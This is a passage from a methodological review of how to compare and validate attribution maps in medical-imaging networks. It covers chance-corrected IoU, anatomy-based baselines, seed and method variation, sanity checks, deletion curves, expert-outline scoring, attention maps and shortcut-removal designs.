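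Centre-of-mass shift is simpler to understand, but it doesn't measure shape. It finds the average position of the attribution in each map, weighted by brightness, and divides the distance between the two positions by the length of the image's diagonal. A map that highlights both lungs has nearly the same centre as one that highlights only the space between them, so the shift between these two maps would be close to zero.

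These measures all quantify how large a difference is. *Agree to Disagree* instead tests whether the difference is systematic, by having a classifier guess which network a map came from. It prefers this test to measures such as cosine similarity, which it describes as too blunt to register small but important changes. Maps from two networks can therefore have a high IoU even when the classifier can tell them apart. For most purposes, a group would do well to report IoU at a fixed mask area, a correlation and one measure that accounts for distance.

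### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two masks each cover a share $p$ of the image, and their positions have nothing to do with each other. A given pixel lies in both masks with probability $p^2$. It lies in at least one with probability $p+p-p^2$, or $2p-p^2$. The IoU to expect by chance is then

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

This is the ratio of the expected areas, which is very close to the expected IoU when the masks contain many independent pixels.

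| Share of the image in each mask | Chance IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.875 | 0.78 |

An IoU of 0.78 is thus far above chance if the masks cover 5% of the image, but no better than chance if they cover 87.5%. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* keeps the top 20% of pixels in every map, which fixes the chance level at 0.11. Other studies keep every pixel above a set brightness, such as a fifth of the maximum, so the mask area and the chance level vary between networks. If the masks cover different shares $p$ and $q$ of the image, the chance level is $pq/(p+q-pq)$, and the highest possible IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger.

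A simple correction for chance agreement is $(\text{IoU}-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the chance level. This equals 0 at chance and 1 for identical masks. In the image-authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson, the Grad-CAM maps from retrained versions of DenseNet161 had an IoU of 0.41 for the top 5% of pixels and 0.58 for the top 25%. The corrected values are 0.39 and 0.51, so chance explains about a third of the increase. The rest presumably arises because the runs agreed better on the general area than on the exact peak.

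Chance levels can also vary from image to image. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, compared maps from mammography networks with radiologists' outlines of cancers. The share of the breast that an outline covered varied more within the dense and non-dense groups than between them, so Jaheen gave each image its own chance level. The same precaution makes sense when comparing two maps.

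### Baselines that include shared anatomy

Random masks are too weak a baseline. Lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so two networks that respond to lungs will produce overlapping maps whether or not they use the same signs of disease. Better baselines keep this shared layout and remove whatever researchers want to test.

The most useful baseline is the average IoU between one network's map of one patient and the other network's map of a different patient, over many random pairs. If the average IoU is 0.70 for the same patient and 0.65 for different patients, most of the agreement reflects the regions these networks usually highlight, and only the remaining 0.05 is specific to the individual patient.

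A related baseline replaces one of the maps with the average map over all other patients. Such averages can perform well. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged the boxes that experts had drawn around pneumonia in the training and validation images. This average, identical for every patient, located pneumonia in new X-rays better than seven of the eight attribution methods they tested.

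A filter that marks conspicuous spots, such as an edge detector, shows how much of a result the image could produce without a network. Jaheen made one by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of each mammogram from a lightly blurred one. Before adjustment for cancer type, the ratio of Grad-CAM brightness inside the cancer to that in the rest of the breast was 45% lower in dense breasts than in others. The filter's ratio was about 26% lower. A good part of Grad-CAM's deficit may therefore come from the images, where cancers in dense tissue stand out less. The extra deficit in Grad-CAM was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

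The last baseline is an untrained network with random weights. If its maps agree with the trained networks' maps about as well as those maps agree with one another, training explains little of the agreement.

*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much agreement shared anatomy can produce on its own, although the study was about fairness. Using 90,595 photographs of the retina from EyePACS, Djoumessi and Berens trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, averaged its maps separately for five ethnic groups, and compared the averages. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions are from their midpoint. The score ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical maps.

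Each patient group's average map scored between 0.89 and 0.92 against the other groups' average maps with the attribution method Score-CAM, and between 0.85 and 0.88 with SmoothGradCAM++. No patient belonged to two groups, so this agreement must come from what the photographs had in common, such as the layout of the retina, the circular frame and the places where lesions usually occur, and from the tendencies of the one network that produced all the maps, rather than from particular patients' lesions. Anatomy alone would probably give a somewhat lower score. Still, researchers who compared the average maps of a central and a federated network and got 0.9 on this score would learn very little from it.

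Averaging causes much of the agreement between group maps. Individual maps scored only 0.53 to 0.57 against the average of their own group with Score-CAM, and 0.43 to 0.50 with SmoothGradCAM++. A lesion that appears in one patient's map fades when that map is averaged with hundreds of others, while the layout they share remains. Researchers should therefore compare maps patient by patient and then average the scores.

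Djoumessi and Berens compared maps only from images the network had classified correctly, which is too little to support their conclusion that it "relies on broadly similar visual evidence" across the groups. The network detected 77% of cases in patients of Indian origin but only 54% in Caucasian patients, so the comparison left out a larger share of the Caucasian patients' cases, where a difference in the evidence might have appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves each group's failures unexplored.

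They also found less agreement for the mildest stage (0.79 to 0.87 with Score-CAM) than for the next stage (0.87 to 0.90), and suggested that maps become more stable as lesions become more visible. This is plausible, but group size may matter too. Asian patients had the lowest score, and they had about 48 test images at the mildest stage before the removal of errors, compared with nearly 870 for Latin American patients. An average over a few dozen maps is noisier, and noise lowers the score. Assigning patients at random to groups of the same sizes would show what score to expect if ethnicity made no difference.

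### Repeating the comparison over seeds

Comparing the maps from one pair of networks gives only one observation of how well networks agree, however many images are compared. The first large test of repeatability in medical imaging, by Arun and colleagues, had this limitation. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in one set of chest X-rays and pneumonia in another, then judged eight attribution methods by four criteria. A method's maps should locate the abnormality, change when random numbers replace the network's weights, stay similar between two trained copies of one architecture (repeatability), and stay similar between two architectures (reproducibility). Every method failed at least one criterion.

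The table gives the lowest and highest SSIM among the eight methods. For comparison, it includes pairs of networks trained on experts' outlines or boxes to locate the abnormality.

| Task | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Two localisation networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.176 to 0.643 | 0.169 to 0.487 | 0.976 |
| Pneumonia | 0.270 to 0.836 | 0.184 to 0.754 | 0.802 |

The gap between the attribution maps and the localisation networks is real but probably exaggerated for collapsed lungs. An outline of a collapsed lung covers a small part of the X-ray, so both networks' outputs are mostly blank, and shared blank areas raise SSIM. Arun and colleagues also used an SSIM of 0.5 as their lower baseline because it is the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint has no particular meaning for these maps. Their comparison of maps from 50 random pairs of images, which they used for the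 test with random weights, would have been a better baseline.

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable method in both tasks, so a group that chose its attribution method by repeatability alone would have picked it. But XRAI failed the test with random weights in both tasks, which means its maps were stable partly because they depended too little on what the network had learned.

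Later work has mostly confirmed that maps vary between training runs. In *Agree to Disagree*, Integrated Gradients maps from the retrained chest X-ray networks were even less consistent, at 0.17, than SHAP maps. Shi, Wang and colleagues found in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research* that retraining classifiers of three-dimensional medical images could produce different and even mutually exclusive maps. They warn against treating such maps as biomarkers. Jaheen trained three architectures with three seeds each and found that the adjusted difference in Grad-CAM scores between dense and non-dense breasts varied as much between seeds as between architectures, so a researcher who trains only one seed per architecture could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the architecture.

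*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* summarises maps by region, which can reduce this variation. But a region may contain both a disease sign and a shortcut.

The repeats need to change the starting weights as well as the data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) shows why, using molecular data from corals under heat stress. Its networks used gradients to select important features, and the paper measured how far the selections overlapped on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The overlap was 0.00 to 0.06 when only the seed changed, and 0.13 to 0.30 when the training samples changed but the starting weights stayed the same. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but if the central and federated networks in a medical comparison start from the same weights, part of their agreement could come from that common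 start.

A good design is to train several networks under each regime, each with a new seed, and compare agreement within a regime with agreement between regimes. If a centrally trained network and a federated one agree about as well as two centrally trained networks do, the change of regime had no visible effect beyond that of the seed. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs share networks, so they carry much less information than 45 independent comparisons.

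### Repeating it over attribution methods

Changing the attribution method can alter a map more than retraining does. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) applied a range of methods to the same networks and 1,000 everyday photographs. The average correlation between two methods' maps was 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny.

Elangovan and Ting asked whether the method also changes which network appears most stable. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. For the first ten passes through the data (epochs), they froze the convolutional layers and trained only the classifier on top, and for the next ten they trained every layer. They saved each network after epoch 8 and epoch 19 and compared the maps from the two versions, using the 2,430 of 3,354 test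 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

The researchers made the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight, as Grad-CAM does, but counts some positions more than others when it averages the gradients. LayerCAM weights every position by its own gradient, which preserves finer detail. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.2 as the mask.

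| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | Correlation, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

The most stable network by IoU, their main measure, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. They conclude that stability is a property of the network and the attribution method together, and that a claim of stability should either name the method or hold under several. They want journals and regulators to require this.

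Under both attribution methods, ranking the three networks by correlation gives the opposite order to ranking them by IoU. ResNet50V2, which the paper calls a "universal failure", has the highest correlation both times, so the choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of attribution method.

Large masks could explain the result for InceptionV3. A threshold of 0.2 keeps everything brighter than a fifth of the peak, which may be most of the image in a diffuse map. The paper does not report the area of the masks, but if they covered 87.5% of the image, unrelated masks would give an IoU of 0.78, almost exactly InceptionV3's score. InceptionV3's maps are also coarser, with 5 × 5 positions for an image of this size, compared with 7 × 7 for the other two networks. ResNet50V2 may show the reverse effect. Its Grad-CAM++ maps became more spread out after fine-tuning, by the paper's entropy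 formula. A map that keeps its pattern but spreads out can have a high correlation with the original and a low IoU, because its mask becomes larger than the original mask.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers weighted the five classes. They averaged the scores within each class, which already gives a rare disease the same weight as a common one. They then weighted the classes by rarity, so tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, received 53% of the total weight. Tuberculosis accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is slightly ahead on the other four classes combined. In a plain average over the images, InceptionV3's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which is negligible on the paper's own scale.

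The reversal still holds under a fairer weighting that counts each class equally, with InceptionV3 ahead by about 0.03 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 ahead by about 0.11 under Grad-CAM++. But the leader changes for only one of the five classes, pneumonia. The evidence is firmer that InceptionV3's score depends heavily on the attribution method. For COVID-19, it drops from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's score barely changes, from 0.825 to 0.818.

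Both versions of each network come from a single training run, so the study can't show whether another seed would give the same ranking. The paper's very small p-values describe variation between images, not between runs. High agreement is also not clearly a good sign in this design. At epoch 8, the convolutional layers had learned only from everyday photographs. If the maps hardly changed afterwards, the network may still have relied on the image regions those general-purpose features picked out, even after ten epochs in which it could have learned features specific to X-rays.

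One objection to Elangovan and Ting is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal. They partly accept this and reply that it is a reason to use more than one method. The reply is sound, but if the methods measure different things, a reversal in the ranking doesn't show that either is wrong. They also say that their metrics measure consistency, not clinical correctness, and that radiologists' annotations would be needed to judge whether the maps match what an expert would look for.

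## Checking the maps against the model and against expert annotation

Attribution maps can agree closely across training regimes and still misrepresent the networks. An attribution method that mostly traces the edges in an image will produce similar maps for any two networks, whatever they have learned. Even a map that accurately reflects the network may highlight a region where no expert would see a sign of the disease. Researchers therefore need to check faithfulness, by comparing the maps with how the network behaves, and plausibility, by comparing them with expert annotations.

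### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether maps depend on what a network has learned. The weight test replaces the weights in the last layer of a trained network with random numbers, then those in the layer before it, and so on back to the input. After each step, the researchers recompute the map for the same image and compare it with the original map. Random weights destroy what the network learned, so a method whose maps hardly change cannot be showing what the network learned.

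In the label test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so a healthy person's scan may be labelled as cancer. They train a second network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it can do only by memorising the images. They then compare its maps of new images with the maps from a network trained on the true labels. Shuffling the labels is in effect a training regime in which a network can learn nothing about the disease. If its maps match the normal network's about as well as the maps from two normal regimes match each other, the agreement between the normal regimes is no evidence of clinical relevance.

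Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the layer randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data.

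The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The shape of a bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps still correlated with the originals when the comparison ignored the signs of the values. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the pixel values, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

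Passing these tests does not show that a method explains the model, since a method that converted the weights into a random pattern would pass both. Failing can also mislead, because the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a random network may respond to that object as strongly as a trained one does. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed. A brain on a black background is closer to the single-object case, so a medical group should be wary of rejecting a method on this test alone.

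### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves test the map of one image at a time. For a deletion curve, the researcher ranks the patches of the image by their attribution, replaces the top 5% with a neutral value, reruns the network and records its confidence. The researcher repeats this with the next 5% until every patch has been replaced. If the map is faithful, confidence drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area.

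The choice of neutral value matters a lot. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as normal, benign or malignant. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes information between them. They removed patches in four ways: replacing them with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which makes the network skip them. The black and white patches were darker or brighter than anything in the test scans. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's internal weights.

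| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Blacking out patches at random lowered the network's confidence almost as fast as following the Grad-CAM map. The training images contained no such dark squares, so the squares probably reduced the network's confidence wherever they fell. A researcher who tried only black patches would have concluded that none of the methods was faithful. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did far better than random deletion.

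Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their own figures suggest a weaker dependence. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The gap between the methods and random deletion did change, so a deletion score means little without the random score beside it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison of six methods whose order changed with the replacement value, and describes both metrics as unreliable in their current form.

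A map can also score well for the wrong reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimised maps directly for the insertion curve and then examined the network's internal computation, reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a plainly incorrect map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing metrics. The underlying problem is that a half-deleted scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may not reflect how it handles a whole scan.

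### Can maps expose a shortcut nobody suspected?

A faithful map of a network that relies on a shortcut should highlight the shortcut. Maps could therefore reveal problems that nobody had thought of, and sometimes they do. The SpRAy method computes maps for many images and groups similar maps so that a person can inspect the unusual groups. Its best-known discovery, cited in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), is that photographers' watermarks had influenced a network's detection of horses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) says that audits based on explanations have repeatedly uncovered failures that weren't obvious in otherwise accurate models.

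But this kind of search depends on the network treating the affected images differently from the rest. A watermark on some of the horse photographs creates an unusual group, but there may be no such group when a cue is present in every image of a class. In the chest X-rays that Zhang and colleagues selected, every training image of an enlarged heart was taken from the same direction, so the maps for those patients would probably have looked like one ordinary group.

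Maps can also miss a shortcut that is plainly visible. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted an artificial patch as a shortcut in photographs of animals and applied Grad-CAM to a sheep that the network had misclassified. The map mainly highlighted the sheep. The paper found the cause by tracing which training images, and which parts of them, had most influenced the prediction. This is only one image, but *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also says that explanations may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even when the model uses it consistently. A few heatmaps that show no shortcut are therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

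Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts can't perceive it. In earlier work, the same researchers showed that networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI used cues to sex and race. They compared the disease maps with maps for sex and race, so they already suspected those attributes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also starts from known sensitive attributes. On this evidence, maps are better for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unsuspected one, so a group that finds nothing odd in its maps has not ruled out a shortcut.

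### Scoring a map against an expert's outline

Plausibility is easier to measure if an expert has outlined the diseased area. The simplest score is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest pixel of the map falls inside the outline. Another is the share of the map's total brightness, usually called its energy, that lies inside:

$$E=\frac{\sum_i A_iM_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, with no negative values, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside.

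Both scores have the same chance level, which is the share $p$ of the image that the outline covers. A randomly chosen pixel lands inside the outline with probability $p$, and a map unrelated to the outline puts a share $p$ of its energy there on average. This baseline is easy to beat, because almost any map will put more energy on the body than on the empty background. If the organ fills a share $b$ of the image and the map stays within it, the chance level rises to $p/b$. Diseases also tend to appear in particular places, which is why the average of the experts' boxes did so well in the study by Arun and colleagues.

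Attribution maps can't realistically be expected to match expert annotations perfectly, because experts also disagree with each other. In 2022, a Stanford group had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays and asked three others to mark the same images independently. The group compared the second set of marks with the reference outlines to set a human standard for seven attribution methods. Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the human standard and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

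In that study, high classification accuracy did not ensure that the map marked the right place. For medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the AUC was 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. The Stanford group pointed out that a poor localization score is hard to interpret, because the network may rely on something outside the outline, or the network may be sound and the map wrong.

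### Stable maps that miss the tumour

In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) measured how stable attribution maps were and where they highlighted the image. Asare fine-tuned six pretrained networks to sort brain MRI images into three types of tumour and no tumour. Expert outlines were available for 165 test images, in which the tumour covered 1.6% of the image on average. To measure stability, Asare added faint noise to 40 images and correlated the new maps with the original ones.

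| Network | Correlation after noise | Pointing-game hit rate | Energy in tumour, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 0.98 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.98 | 8.5% | 3.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.96 | 13.9% | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.92 | 25.5% | 5.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.85 | 17.6% | 3.7 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.59 | 7.3% | 1.2 |

The location scores are for Grad-CAM. DINOv2-L tied for the most stable maps, but their brightest point hit the tumour in only one of the 165 images. The best hit rate of any network and method, 25.5%, came from the network ranked fourth for stability. A map can therefore be stable under noise and still miss the tumour, although stability under noise is not the same as agreement between training regimes.

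Asare concludes that the maps located tumours poorly. This is fair for the brightest point, although its 25.5% hit rate is about 16 times chance. Each of the 49 positions in a ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny map covers about 2% of the image, which is more than the average tumour, so the brightest point can easily miss a tumour that the network used. Coarse maps can't fully explain the poor results, though, because MedSigLIP-448 has a 32 × 32 grid and did worse, and Integrated Gradients, which scores every pixel, never exceeded a 20% hit rate on the 40 images tested.

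The overlap scores are more encouraging than they look. Asare compared the brightest 20% of each map with the tumour outline, and EfficientNetV2-M had an IoU of only 0.076. But when the outline covers 1.6% of the image, the IoU cannot exceed about 0.08, and chance would give 0.015. The brightest 20% must therefore have contained most of the tumour in most images. That is useful for finding the right part of the brain, but the highlighted area also includes much besides the tumour.

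DINOv2-L is a rare case in which a bad map can be told from a bad network, and the fault probably lay mainly with Grad-CAM. For a subset of 40 images, the Grad-CAM maps put 42% of their energy in the outer tenth of the image, which would suggest that the network relied on the border or the background. Yet blacking out everything except the brain lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. When Asare made perturbation maps of the same network, the brightest point hit the tumour in 11 of the 40 images. The Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight randomisation test, which confirms that passing it guarantees little.

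The study trained each network with a single seed. Only six of the 165 outlined images came from patients absent from the training data and had no near-duplicates there, so the location scores may not carry over to new patients.

Scores relative to chance can mislead when the targets differ in size. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps for endoscopy images scored 3.6 times chance on polyps, and concludes that the maps focused on the lesion. The brain tumour researchers called their maps poor even though the best Grad-CAM result was 5.8 times chance. These verdicts could both be right. If a polyp covers 15% of an image, 3.6 times chance is 54% of the map's energy, whereas 5.8 times chance on the brain tumours was only 9.5%. Researchers should report the share of energy as well as the ratio.

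### Alzheimer's maps against 77 earlier studies

An outline drawn on one patient's scan shows where the disease is in that patient, but not whether the highlighted feature is associated with the disease in other people. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, used a reference that comes closer to showing such an association. They combined 77 published analyses of brain scans, covering 3,817 people, into one map of the regions where Alzheimer's disease is associated with a loss of tissue. None of these analyses used the collection of scans on which Wang, Honnorat and colleagues trained their networks.

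Wang and colleagues' best design classified 502 people as having Alzheimer's disease or not with 87% accuracy. They averaged the attribution maps for all 502 scans, making each map with a network that had not trained on that scan, and measured the average map's overlap with the reference map. The Dice score was 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.50 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The weights of a simpler linear classifier scored 0.48. All the attribution methods highlighted the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease is well known to damage.

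This is evidence that the networks' maps reflect the disease, but the scores make the match look closer than it is. A Dice score of 0.55 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.38. For each score, Wang and colleagues also tried 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold and reported the one that overlapped most with the reference map. Smoothing made sense because the reference map was also smooth, but they could have chosen the settings on half of the brain and reported the overlap on the other half.

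Guided Grad-CAM's high score is a further reason for caution, because its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Part of the overlap may come from the structure of brain scans. Repeating the 850-setting search with a randomised network would show how much.

The researchers also ran a test with a known answer, brightening the hippocampus in half of a set of scans from healthy people so that nothing else consistently separated the two classes. In this test, the best Dice score for Integrated Gradients was 0.80. The method can evidently find a localised signal when it is the only one, but real scans contain many signals at once.

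### Better-placed maps without more faithful ones

A training method can make a map highlight more accurate locations without making the map more faithful to the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* tested Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which trains directly for consistency. CGC adds a term to the loss function that rewards the network when the map of a flipped or cropped image matches the original image's map after the same flip or crop. It uses no expert outlines. The researchers trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, with and without CGC, and averaged the results over five groups of patients.

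| Measure | Standard training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing-game hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Energy inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last measure, region removal, deletes whole image regions in order of their average attribution. With CGC, both location scores rose substantially, but the faithfulness scores were mixed: insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between patient groups, so they are best read as no detectable change in faithfulness. A reader shown only the location scores could easily have believed that CGC made the network rely more on the tumour.

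The pituitary tumours are the most puzzling case. The standard network classified 95% of them correctly, but the brightest point of its map fell on the tumour only 7% of the time. Some of the known clues outside the tumour in this dataset come from how the slices were chosen. A pituitary tumour always grows at the base of the brain, so the level of the slice might be enough to identify it. The maps could be faithful to a network that used the surrounding anatomy, or they could be too coarse for such a small target. The expert outlines in Asare's benchmark come from the same dataset, so either explanation could also apply to some of its low scores.

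A high score wouldn't settle the question either, because the network could be using any texture, brightness or scanner artefact inside the outline.

### Attention maps show where, not what

Studies of transformers often present attention maps as if they were attribution maps, but they are different things. At each layer of a transformer, a patch or word gathers information from the others. The result is a weighted sum,

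$$o=\sum_j M_jV_j$$

where $M_j$ is the attention weight on patch $j$ and $V_j$, called the value, is the content taken from that patch. The weights are positive and add up to 1. An attention map displays only the weights. An attribution map estimates how much each patch affects the final score for a chosen class, which also depends on the values and on all the later layers.

Suppose patch A has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while patch B has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Patch A contributes nothing and patch B contributes 0.5, so the whole result comes from the patch that looks dim in the attention map.

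Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) made a strong case for the plausibility of attention maps in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*. A radiologist who didn't know which network had produced each map judged that their transformer's attention maps pointed to the core of the lesion in 57 of 150 cases, while a convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps did so in none. There was only one rater, and the comparison changed both the network and the type of map, so it can't show which made the difference.

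Poolpol and colleagues tested faithfulness on the same kind of transformer and found that attention maps did better than chance but worse than the best attribution maps. With attention masking, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.407 for the last layer's attention, compared with 0.512 for random deletion and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining a specific class, since its score worsened to 0.475 when the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes.

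*Beyond Attention Maps* tests attention weights and values separately, using paired scans. One model was fine-tuned on liver scans with contrast agent and the other on scans without it, and their attention maps were similar (average cosine similarity 0.651). Contrast agent can make a lesion easier to see without moving it, so the models could attend to the same place but extract different information from it. To test this, the researchers chose questions that the contrast model answered correctly and the non-contrast model answered incorrectly. They then transferred either the attention weights or the values from one model to the other, at every layer, for the same patient.

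| What the researchers transferred | Non-contrast model's accuracy | Contrast model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | +21.2 points | −10.8 points |
| Values | +33.0 points | −19.9 points |

The values had the larger effect in both directions. This matters when comparing training regimes because two networks can attend to the heart while one extracts information about its outline and the other about a pacemaker. Their attention maps would agree without showing this difference, which is the most important one.

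The attention weights also mattered, since transferring them had more than half the effect of transferring the values. The choice of questions also inflates all four figures. The non-contrast model initially got every question wrong and the contrast model got every one right, so any disturbance could only raise the first model's accuracy and lower the second's. Transferring the values may have had a larger effect simply because it disturbs a model more. Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the gains, though, because adding noise to the attention weights while transferring the values reduced the improvement from 33.0 to 28.3 points.

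## Choosing training regimes whose agreement is informative

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI scans from 128 patients and 290 healthy people. They prepared the scans in three ways: unaligned, roughly aligned with a standard brain, and warped to fit it closely. The average attribution maps looked much the same in all three cases and mostly highlighted the scalp and skull.

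The researchers also trained networks on skull-stripped scans, from which software had removed everything outside the brain. The maps again looked alike across the three alignments, but now they highlighted the edge of the brain. Anyone who saw only these maps could easily have called them clinically relevant, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the cortex, which lies at that edge. Changing the alignment had little effect on which area the maps highlighted, whatever features the networks were using, but skull-stripping moved it. Only the comparison between scans with and without skull-stripping gave a reason to ask whether the highlighted edge was a sign of the disease or a product of the software.

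### Designing the comparison

Agreement is strong evidence only if a shortcut would probably have made the maps disagree. A research group can arrange this by listing the shortcuts it suspects, making each one useless to at least one of the networks it trains, and recording its predictions before looking at any results.

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) classify confounders in medical images, which gives a starting point for the list. Some are features of the patient, including demographic attributes such as sex and age, and variations in anatomy. Others are objects in the image, such as tubes and text tags, or properties of the imaging, such as noise, blur and scanner settings. The researchers advise identifying the actual cue behind a demographic attribute. In photographs of skin, for example, ethnicity may stand in for skin colour. A group should also list every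 step of its own preprocessing, since software can leave traces that differ between patients and healthy people.

The group can remove some shortcuts from the images, for example by cropping out a text tag. It can't remove a patient's sex this way, so it has to balance the training data to have the same proportion of women among the diseased and the healthy. Sex then no longer helps to predict the disease.

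The group then compares the original network with the one trained without the shortcut, on test images where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. "Agree" in the table means that the two networks' maps are about as similar as those of two networks that differ only in seed.

| Maps | Accuracy of the original network | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | About the same | It did not need this shortcut |
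| Agree | Clearly worse | The shortcut is in the same place as the disease sign |
| Differ | Clearly worse | It relied on the shortcut |
| Differ | About the same | The disease has several usable signs, or the maps are unreliable |

The second row shows why maps alone are not enough. A network that detects pacemakers can have the same map as one that uses the heart's outline, but only the first should fail on patients without pacemakers.

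Removing a shortcut nearly always changes something else too. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a drop in accuracy may only reflect a smaller training set. Training a third network on a random subset of the original data, equal in size to the balanced set, controls for this. There may also be too few patients to balance the data at all. In the Alzheimer's data used by *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, the researchers could not build both a heavily skewed training set and a perfectly balanced one of the same size. Synthetic images are another option. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses artificial brain scans with and without planted biases. Researchers then know which biases were added, but not which ones a real hospital's scans contain.

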